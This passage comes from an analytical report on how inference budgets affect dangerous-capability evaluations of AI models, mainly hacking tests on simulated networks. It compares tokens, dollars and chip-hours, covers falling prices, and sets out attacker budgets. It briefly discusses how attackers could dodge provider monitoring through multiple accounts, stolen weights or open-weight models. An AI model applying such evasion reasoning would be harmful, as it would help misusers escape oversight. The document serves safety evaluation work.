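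All of this evidence comes from hacking and software tasks, and the longest software tasks already need far more than 50 million tokens. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode tasks that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

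### Attacks on whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks are short, so AISI tests longer attacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through. In The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines, the model starts without a password and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

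AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and no model finished with a budget below 30 million. Under AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens, every run would have failed, even for models that could complete the whole attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder. In later tests, AISI reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was twice as reliable on The Last Ones.

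McFadyen and colleagues analysed the curves of five models on this range, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off because it could get no further into the network. Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high score, with few steps left to gain. Both slopes are close to zero at the cap, so the slope has to be read together with the score.

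AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, differs from The Last Ones in having stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost of the successful runs:

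| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But judging by the median costs and times, a cap of $100 per run would have turned at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes into failures, and a 24-hour limit would have done the same to at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven. Neither limit sounds unreasonable for a safety test, but either could have made a model that always succeeds look unreliable.

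GPT-5.6 Sol's failures call for the same caution. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The attack was easier than a real one because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The same $168 might therefore not get an attacker into a real company. These conditions do not explain the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, because all of them faced the same range.

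### The missing curves for biology

None of these experiments measured help with biological weapons, a central concern of many frontier safety frameworks. HealthBench is the closest, but it tests medical conversations, and its curve is flat in large part because of how the runs ended.

AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Feedback is often like this in laboratory work, since an experiment can take days to fail and may not reveal why. Advice on laboratory procedures might therefore improve less with a larger budget than hacking does. Other biology tasks involve writing and running analysis software, where a model can check its work much as it does in programming, so scores could rise steeply. Neither the hacking results nor HealthBench can settle this, so a developer that wants to claim a plateau in biology would have to run biology tasks at several budgets,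 with both long runs and repeated attempts.

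## Dollars, tokens or computation: what each unit holds fixed

AISI capped its hacking tests in tokens, ARC Prize capped its leaderboard in dollars, and Irregular capped its runs in turns. A tester can convert between these units for a given model at a given price, but the conversion no longer holds once the model, the price or the hardware changes. For example, ARC Prize's estimate of the cost of o3's tokens rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, while the token counts stayed the same.

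### What each unit leaves open

| Unit | What it counts | What can change while it stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning | Computation per token, price per token, how much the model achieves with each |
| Dollars at list price | Tokens of each type times the seller's published price | The number of tokens, whenever the seller changes the price |
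| Dollars of real cost | What running the model costs a particular actor | Chip prices, electricity, discounts, how many requests share a chip |
| Chip-hours | Chips reserved, times hours | The type of chip, how busy it is, the efficiency of the software |
| Operations | Arithmetic steps the chips perform | Time and cost, which also depend on memory and connections between chips |
| Attempts | Fresh starts at a task | The length of each attempt |
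| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | How many copies of the model run at once, and how fast |

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, because software can log them even for a model that runs on a company's own servers. But tokens from different models can take very different amounts of computation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold.

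Some models also achieve more with each token. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often need fewer tokens before they start solving tasks, so the same token cap tends to restrict an old model more than a new one.

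Even on one model, the price of a million tokens depends on how many are input and how many are output. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Agents resend much of their history at every step, and sellers often charge less for this cached input because they have already processed it. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot's control system could consult a larger model, Astra, which used 3.18 million tokens. About 74% of them were cached input and only 6% were output.

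Capping the number of attempts does little to fix the inference budget unless the length of each attempt is also capped. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier hacking evaluations that allowed from 3 to 30 attempts per task. The paper's own runs allowed between 10 and 30 rounds of interaction, so ten attempts at the longest setting could take three times as many rounds as ten at the shortest.

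Limiting elapsed time does not fix the cost. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer programs, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the highest score in almost the same time as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $0.11 per task compared with $0.71 for GPT-6 Astra. Time can still limit an attacker who has to finish before a defender notices.

Chip-hours include time when the chips are idle. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that ran training experiments on graphics processors (GPUs) for four days. Their jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75%. Counting operations excludes idle time, but inference speed also depends on how quickly chips can read memory and exchange data. Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents,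 measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The case for dollars

Dollars provide a common scale for comparing models with very different tokens. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared three frontier models with five others, most of them smaller and cheaper. The five used more tokens at every level of task difficulty but cost two to three times less per trial. A tight token cap would therefore cut them off before the frontier models, and a tight dollar cap would reverse that order. An attacker choosing between the models has more reason to care about cost than token count.

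A dollar budget can also cover more than the model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses cost as the common measure for agents that attack computer systems and agents that defend them, and it counts spending on tools as well as inference. A defending agent may have to decide whether extra information about an alert is worth paying for, and a token cap would not count that expense.

Attackers' resources and human experts' fees are also measured in dollars. If a hired hacker would charge $5,000 for a job, a company can compare that fee directly with a model's cost per success, but it needs a token price to compare the fee with 50 million tokens.

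Testers can apply a dollar cap by converting it into tokens for each model. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting work, does this with a $5 budget. For Grok-4.5, the budget came to 1,041,660 tokens, or about $4.80 per million. The instructions stated this limit so that the model could pace itself. If the price halved, the same $5 would allow about twice as many tokens.

This dependence on price is also the main weakness of dollars, because the seller can change the list price at any time. *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026) describes a system that rewrites computer-checked proofs under a cap of $3 per problem. Some of the work ran on Google's Argon model at an introductory price, which Google had announced it would later double. A run that spent its full $3 on Argon would cost $6 at the later price for the same tokens.

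A model may not have a single list price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a model with three prices at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the developer's ordinary price as recorded by a marketplace, and the prices of resellers. Buyers may also pay less than any list price, through discounts for cached input, requests that can wait, committed use or large companies. In the proof project, one set of research sessions cost about $462 at list prices, but only $234 of that was charged to a card. The project also used cloud credits and a subscription.

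The seller's own cost is a separate figure that depends on chips, electricity and batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that they share the cost of the hardware. A seller may charge far more than its cost, or charge less to win customers. List prices are therefore a reasonable guide to what customers pay, but a poor one to what the developer, or someone with stolen weights, would have to spend.

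### The case for computation

A budget set in computation stays the same when sellers change their prices. It also applies to people who don't buy from a seller at all. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (weights), and run it on their own chips. Similarly, someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it themselves. As Ord points out, the thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Both kinds of user are limited by how many chips they can get and for how long.

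Wei and colleagues defined an attacker's budget as an amount of computation, allowing 8 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, to improve an open-weight model's results on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The attacker could divide the hours between preparing the model and running it. The basic set-up averaged 58% success on a single try, and the best use of the budget improved on that by more than 40%. If the 40% is relative to the baseline, as the paper's wording suggests, the success rate reached at least 81%. The largest gains came when the attacker could start again after a failure, so part of the improvement reflects having more than one try.

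At Amazon's rental prices, the 8 GPU-hours cost less than $36. If those prices halved, they would cost less than $18, but the result for 8 GPU-hours would not change. Wei and colleagues chose a very small budget to show how much an attacker could gain from it, not to estimate what attackers have.

The study could use GPU-hours because it ran an open-weight model. Outside testers usually can't do the same for a closed model, since they don't know how many chips the company uses to serve a request.

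Claims about computation can also go out of date. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed benchmark score about threefold a year. They count better training data and smaller models that imitate larger ones as better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for one benchmark as 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and cautions that it comes from a small number of open-weight models over a short period. A claim that no model can do some task in 8 GPU-hours therefore probably won't stay true for years, though a claim about what one fixed model can do with that much computation may.

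### A customer, a buyer of stolen access and a state

Dollars work well for a customer who pays list price for a closed model, because the customer's limit is an amount of money and the tester can look up the price. A budget in chip-hours would be useless, since the customer neither chooses nor sees the chips. The tester still has to allow for discounts. A customer who gets half price by accepting slower service can buy for $1,000 what the tester recorded as a $2,000 budget.

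Suppose someone buys stolen or resold access at a tenth of the list price. Their $1,000 buys tokens with a list price of $10,000. With the invented model from the first section, they could complete 26 of the 100 dangerous tasks, which is above the capability threshold of 25. A tester who allowed $1,000 at list price would have found only 18. If the attacker instead uses a stolen account, they spend almost nothing, and are limited only by the account's usage limits and the time before its owner notices. A token budget can describe both situations, provided the tester can estimate how many tokens such a person could obtain.

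A state with its own data center pays no list price and has already bought its chips. Besides using electricity and staff, an attack mainly takes those chips away from other work, so the state's budget is best measured in chip-hours. For example, a hypothetical attack that runs 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. The tester also has to know what kind of data center the state has, because capacities vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

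Chip-hours apply only to models the state can run itself, whether they are its own, open-weight or stolen. If the state uses a closed model through a company's service, it is like any other customer, or any other user of stolen access, but with a larger budget.

So neither dollars nor computation fits all three actors, but a token count for a named model can be converted for each of them. Multiplying it by the list price gives the customer's cost, and multiplying it by a lower price gives the cost to the buyer of stolen access. Dividing it by the tokens the model processes per chip-hour gives the chip-hours the state would need. If a tester reports only a dollar total, the second and third calculations are impossible.

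### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token counts by historical prices to calculate the cost of running three benchmarks, then used regressions to hold the score constant. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) followed the cheapest models that reached fixed scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu used list prices from across the market and adjusted them for the models' capability.

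| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to a fixed score, since 2023 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Running an index at a fixed score | 27- to 73-fold | 6 to 8 months |
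| Zhu | A token at constant quality, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4) | about 4.5 years |

Zhu's estimate is much lower partly because it follows the whole market, while the other three focus on the cheapest models that reach a given score. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that works, so those three are more relevant to a ceiling claim. Zhu also found no fall in price from January to July 2026 and could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all. But Zhu's data on completed tasks covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

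The rate also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An older estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but Epoch AI has since called it less than ideal evidence, in part because it does not account for reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla's range also depends heavily on how it is calculated. The 73-fold figure is a median, and the 27-fold figure is a weighted average that leaves out one score level. Including that level raises the average to about 32,000-fold, largely because of one expensive model, o1.

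Striking examples can overstate how fast prices usually fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. The average from the same research is 13-fold a year.

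None of these estimates covers dangerous tasks. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and may be more brittle elsewhere, so the price of real hacking ability could be falling more slowly. Planning for prices to fall 5- to 13-fold a year seems sensible, but a tester should not count on that rate for any particular task.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. A fixed dollar cap can therefore become more than enough for last year's models while cutting off this year's best model early.

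### When a dollar-based claim expires

If the price falls tenfold, reaching the threshold with the invented model costs $1,000 instead of $10,000. A report that put the model below the threshold at $1,000 was correct on the day of the test but is now out of date, because the inference that the test bought for $1,000 would now cost only $100.

If the price falls by a factor of r each year, a test with a cap of B covers an actor who can spend A for

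> t = log(B/A) / log(r) years.

If the cap is $10,000, the actor can spend $1,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, t is one year. It is about 17 months if the price falls fivefold a year and 11 months if it falls 13-fold. If the cap equals the actor's budget, t is zero, so the claim starts to go out of date as soon as the price falls. A tester who wants a result to last has to set the cap well above the actor's current budget. The formula also assumes that the actor's budget stays the same.

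How soon a claim expires also depends on whether it covers one model or any model. A claim about one named model goes out of date when that model becomes cheaper to run. Zhu found that existing models' own list prices fell only about 7% a year on average, so the claim could last for years, although one large price cut could make it outdated immediately. A claim that nobody can buy a certain level of ability for $1,000 also fails when any newer model offers that ability for less. At the rates Roodman and Gundlach and colleagues found, a tenfold margin would last between 11 and 17 months. Both kinds of claim need to include the date of the price, and the broader kind needs a much earlier expiry date.

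### What to record with each result

Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the cost of running their benchmarks. The proof-rewriting project goes further. It gives the spending on every problem at list prices, notes that the marketplace charged 99% of that amount, and recalculates the spending on Argon at Google's later price. Adding the hardware would let a reader work out the budget for someone who owns chips. An entry for an invented model might look like this:

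| Item | Example entry for one task |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model M, 1 December 2026 version, maximum reasoning |
| Cap | 10 attempts, $1,000 in total at list price |
| Tokens used | 100 million new input, 1 billion cached input, 60 million output including reasoning |
| List price per million tokens | $2 new input, $0.20 cached input, $10 output; developer's price on 1 December 2026 |
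| Cost at list price | $1,000 |
| Amount paid | $800 after a discount |
| Paid tools | None |
| Hardware | 200 chip-hours on H100s |
| Elapsed time | 25 hours, with attempts in parallel |
| Expiry | 1 December 2027 for an actor with $100 per task, if the price falls tenfold a year |

An outside tester of a closed model may have to record the hardware as "unknown". If the developer can supply the figure, it makes a large difference to the comparison with a state. The hypothetical state with 720,000 chip-hours on the same chips could run 3,600 tasks at this cap, or use 3,600 times the cap on a single task, far more than the test covered.

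## The argument for taking the cap from the attacker, and the objections

A model's failure at a $1,000 cap is poor evidence about what a state could do with that model and thousands of times as much money. One response is to base the cap on the attacker's budget, which is the last of the four rules in the first section.

### The premises

A capability threshold concerns what some actor could do with the model. What the model does depends on its inference budget, and that actor can use a larger budget than the evaluation's cap allows. Therefore, a failure at the cap does not show that the actor would fail.

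Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, made this case in an essay he posted on X in June 2026. The first section's comparison between test budgets under $100 and a state's $10 million, which is at least 100,000 times as much, comes from *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown's slides for a Stanford lecture. The slides give no calculation for the $10 million, so the figure illustrates scale more than it estimates a budget. In *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), an interview on the No Priors podcast, Brown said that most companies' safety policies don't specify the budget for testing a model. He declined to say whether companies should release their models anyway.

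In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Tommaso Cerruti (2026) adds an economic reason for premise 3. An attacker can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and spend more on the promising ones. A large enough payoff justifies the cost. Cerruti wants every safety claim to be labelled with the conditions under which it holds.

In the notation of the first section, f(b) is the share of tasks the model solves at budget b. Let p be the threshold, B the cap and A the attacker's budget. The test shows that f(B) < p, but the company needs to know whether f(A) < p. If A is no larger than B, the test result implies that f(A) < p. If A is larger, f(A) < p only if the curve stays below p from B to A, a range the testers did not measure.

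So the argument doesn't show that the attacker would succeed. It also doesn't strictly require a test at A, since a clear plateau or a sound projection could cover the range between B and A.

Premise 2 became true fairly recently. Brown told No Priors that $10 million would not have got much more out of GPT-3 than $10. The premise is still false for some tasks. A model that can't recall Abraham Lincoln's date of birth may do better with a little time to think, but a week won't help it further.

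Premise 3 doesn't depend on the attacker being a state if the cap is low enough. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that 100 million tokens of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost about $85 on a simulated network attack. At that rate, AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, and almost any attacker could spend more than that.

Brown's best example of an ability that nobody had paid to find is a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in 2026, and other people then found that they could steer GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, to the same disproof. Brown guesses that a general-purpose set-up that lists possible strategies and explores each in turn could have found it without steering for between $1,000 and $100,000,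 but nobody had tried. The people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, which weakens the example, but it still shows that a model can be on sale for some time before anyone learns what it can do with a larger budget.

### Unlimited budgets

If testers must allow for anything an attacker might spend, it seems they can never say that a model cannot do something. Even random guessing works eventually. Thane Ruthenis makes this point about mathematical proofs in a forum post, and Brown makes it about sudoku.

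But the sudoku example also shows why this is less damaging than it looks. A puzzle with 30 numbers filled in has 51 empty squares, so there are 9^51 ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10^48. A computer making a trillion random guesses a second would need around 10^29 years. The claim that this computer cannot solve the puzzle by guessing is therefore true at every budget anyone will ever have, even though it is false if the budget is unlimited. Ruthenis accepts this too, and says what matters is whether a method reaches its target in a feasible time.

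Cryptographers have long worked this way. Anyone with unlimited time could break an ordinary cipher by trying every key, so cryptographers use concrete security, which *GAUGE* (2026) describes as measuring an attack's success against the resources it uses. If a cipher has 2^128 possible keys, it is useful to claim that it resists an attacker who can try 2^80 of them, even though trying them all would break it.

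The attacker's budget limits a ceiling claim in the same way, provided that testers fix the budget in advance. Otherwise, a critic can always say that a state could spend $100 million, and a company can find reasons to lower the figure after seeing the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers report results at attempt budgets they set beforehand, along with the stopping rule.

### Attackers who can already hire experts

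A government with $10 million to spend on a cyberattack can hire good hackers and probably already employs some. The attackers with the largest budgets may therefore get the least uplift, which is the extra ability an actor gets from the model. A novice may gain a lot but can't afford much inference.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's resources, such as money, staff and equipment, to the rungs of a ladder. States, criminal organisations and novices start with different numbers of rungs, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. In a study that CSIS describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant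 difference to whether participants completed the work. A larger inference budget would not have given the novices practical skill or a better laboratory.

The evidence on who gains most from AI in hacking is mixed. According to Help Net Security's *AI expected to increase volume, impact of cyberattacks*, analysts at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected less-skilled hackers to benefit particularly. That fits the objection, but the assessment dates from January 2024, before reasoning models. In a later assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. If so, the richest attackers may gain a good deal after all.

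Even an attacker who can hire experts may find a model cheaper. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the best run by Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. It completed 22 steps, which Bowley estimates would take an expert roughly 6 hours, so the model cost about $13 per hour of expert work. Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the attack, cost five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400. If the whole attack takes an expert 14 hours, as Bowley estimates, that is about $29 per hour of expert work, or $20 if it takes 20 hours, as AISI estimates. Few experts would break into a network at those rates, and a hired expert can refuse, demand more money or go to the police.

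Extra inference can also substitute for skill. In AISI's tests of seven models on two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to achieve this. Uplift could therefore be largest for attackers with money but no hackers, such as a fraud gang or a government without a cyber programme.

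The objection does expose a gap in premise 1. "Some actor" has to mean an actor who would gain something important from the model, whether a new ability or a large increase in speed or scale. The cap should then come from the largest budget among those actors, which may be much smaller than the largest in the world.

### Heavy use that someone might notice

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how much each customer uses it. Someone who spends $10 million on hacking through one account will probably attract attention, and the company can close the account. On this view, the relevant budget is the smaller of what the attacker can afford and what the attacker can spend before the company steps in.

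This is reasonable for closed models that stay closed, but it fails for open-weight models, which people can run where the developer can't see them. AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Monitoring therefore delays attackers' access to a given level of ability more than it prevents it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can also avoid the developer's monitoring, and a paying customer can spread repeated attempts over many accounts.

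Monitoring customers for misuse is itself a safeguard, so a company that lowers the attacker's budget because it would notice heavy use is relying on a safeguard to show that it doesn't need safeguards. It would do better to report what the model can do at the full budget, then argue separately that its monitoring would stop an attacker from spending that much.

Repeated attempts may also be detected. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that leave the target unchanged, such as taking apart a program on the attacker's own computer, from attacks that change it. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can't make a thousand attempts. Their model allows the attacker only one try at this second kind of attack. A large inference budget still helps, because the attacker can study the target, build a copy and practise on it. For these attacks,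 a tester should allow plenty of inference for preparation but very few attempts on the real target.

### How far a guess can be wrong

Attackers don't publish their budgets, so any estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error matters less than it seems, because scores often rise with the logarithm of the budget. In the invented example, where the threshold is 25 dangerous tasks out of 100, a twofold error changes the result by about 2.4 tasks and a tenfold error by 8. Neither error would change the conclusion if the model solves 5 tasks at the estimated budget, but the tenfold error would if it solves 22.

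Testers also need only an upper limit on what the attacker would spend. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends replacing the attacker with a test team that is at least as capable. Its example is 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely lone terrorists and probably be more capable. Similarly, a company that is unsure whether a criminal group would spend $5,000 or $50,000 on a target can test at $50,000. The risk is that the company adds safeguards against a group that would never have spent that much.

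Redwood Research doubts that any team could substitute for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps finding better ways to use existing models. It suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. That works while the company controls the model, but once the weights are public, a worrying result comes too late for the company to withdraw the model.

When the range of plausible budgets is wide, testers can instead report the budget at which the model crosses the threshold, which is about $7,500 per task for the invented model. Security experts can then judge whether any relevant attacker would spend that much. This is easier than estimating the attacker's budget from scratch, and they can revise their answer later without a new test. However, the testers have to test up to that budget, or close enough to it to project the crossing.

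A fixed cap also involves a guess, although nobody has to write it down. A company that relies on a model's failure at $1,000 is assuming that no attacker who matters would spend more, or that more money wouldn't help. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) asks decision-makers to make such assumptions explicit by stating what they propose to do, the claim that would justify it, the attacker they have in mind, the test budget, how much uncertainty they accept, and which kinds of attack they left out.

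### Fixed caps and plateaus

A cap based on the attacker's budget changes whenever estimates of that budget change, which makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it deliberately held its cap at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

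AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, so results under it can show a trend but can't establish the limit of a model's abilities. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. Fixed caps also hide differences between methods of attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that the resources needed for different attacks on a model's safeguards can vary by orders of magnitude even when each attack gets the same number of queries.

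Testers can mostly get both scores from one run, because a run at the attacker's budget also shows what the model had achieved by 2.5 million tokens. But a model that knows its limit may pace itself differently under a smaller one.

A tester could instead raise the budget until performance plateaus, which seems to avoid the argument about attackers. This may be the best rule for tasks that depend on recalling facts, because performance levels off early and testing takes little compute. It is much harder to use for hacking. Brown told No Priors that current models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks if the software around them is good enough, while companies release new models every two or three months. A tester who waits for the plateau may finish after the model has been replaced.

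A plateau above the threshold causes a different problem. Suppose a model levels off at 34 tasks, but needs $100,000 per task to get there. The plateau rule puts it over the threshold of 25, even if the company is only worried about attackers with $500. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter here, because the high end is informative about well-resourced actors and the low end about misuse by people with fewer resources.

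### A hobbyist, a criminal group and a state

The table shows the three rules applied to the invented model that keeps gaining 8 tasks with every tenfold increase in budget. The attackers' budgets are also invented, except for Brown's $10 million.

| | Hobbyist | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per task | $500 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Tasks solved at that budget | about 16 | about 32 | 50 |
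| Result with the attacker's budget as the cap | below | reached | reached |
| Result with a fixed cap of $1,000 (18 tasks) | below | below | below |
| Result under the plateau rule | none, still rising | none, still rising | none, still rising |

For the hobbyist, the fixed cap and the attacker's budget match. A fixed cap of $10,000 would have raised a false alarm, because the model solves 26 tasks at that budget.

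By AISI's figures, $500 buys five runs of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, or, with open-weight models, ten using GLM-5.2 or about 420 using DeepSeek V4-Pro. More runs don't make up for a weaker model, though. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

The hobbyist's result also goes out of date quickly. The model reaches the threshold for $500 once the same ability costs a fifteenth as much, which takes about 13 months if prices fall 13-fold a year. Brown's slides suggest that something costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, but at 13-fold a year, that 10,000-fold fall would take more than three and a half years.

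The fixed cap fails for the criminal group. Suppose the group would earn $50,000 from each target, so it has no reason to spend more than that on one. The model solves 18 tasks under the $1,000 cap and looks safe, but it solves about 32 with a $50,000 cap.

The group would also care about cost per success, which AISI and Irregular expect to fall and then rise again as the budget for each run grows. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste money after the model has gone wrong. If a $100 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $1,000 run 20% and a $10,000 run 40%, the costs per success are $10,000, $5,000 and $25,000, so the group would buy $1,000 runs. Ten of those would cost $10,000 and, if the attempts are independent, give the group an 89% chance of at least one success. A tester who allowed $10,000 per run would report a 40% success rate.

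The model solves 50 of the 100 tasks on the state's budget, but that number alone doesn't show how much the state would gain. If the state's own hackers can already do 45 of the tasks, the model might add as few as 5 new ones or as many as 50, depending on the overlap. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, and the tester would need that comparison before basing the cap on the state. If the overlap is nearly complete and the model wouldn't let the state attack much faster or more widely, the cap should be the criminal group's $50,000.

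All three rules would give the same result for a model that stopped improving at 18 tasks, because no budget would take it to 25. They can also give the same result for a very capable model. With its safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every run at a median cost of $168, so testers would have seen it succeed under a $1,000 cap, a hobbyist's $500 or a state's $10 million. Once a model has succeeded within the attacker's budget, testers don't need to spend the rest. *The Illusion of Evaluation* makes a similar point about chemical weapons, where one verified case of useful help can be enough to justify restricting access.

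Failures are far more expensive to establish. If the company also worries about a second state, with $10 million to spend per task and no hackers of its own, the cap goes back up to $10 million. A test of 100 tasks at that cap could cost $1 billion, so Brown's slides call for evaluators to project results from smaller budgets.

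## What attackers and deployers can and will spend

Before paying for a $1 billion test, a company should ask whether any attacker would really put $10 million into a single task. That depends on three quantities. Affordability is the money or chip time that an actor has. Worth is what the goal would bring them, in money or in some other form. Access is how much inference they can get before a seller closes their account or their time runs out. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another, so the smallest sets the plausible budget:

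> plausible budget = min(what the actor can afford, what the goal is worth to them, what their access allows)

Each of these invented actors runs into a different limit:

| Actor (invented) | Can afford | Goal is worth | Access allows | Plausible budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extremist | $800 | everything they have | $5,000 | $800 |
| Extortion gang | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
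| State using a closed model through one customer account | $10 million | $2 million | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The invented model from the first section, which reaches its threshold at 25 dangerous tasks, would solve about 17 tasks on the extremist's budget, 32 on the gang's and 24 on the state's. A tester who looked only at the state's wealth would have expected 50. But a second account would double the state's budget to $10,000 and let the model solve 26 tasks, which is past the threshold, so a conclusion that relies on an access limit can quickly become wrong.

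### How much money attackers have

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted hacking operations into five "operational capacity" categories in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the definitions:

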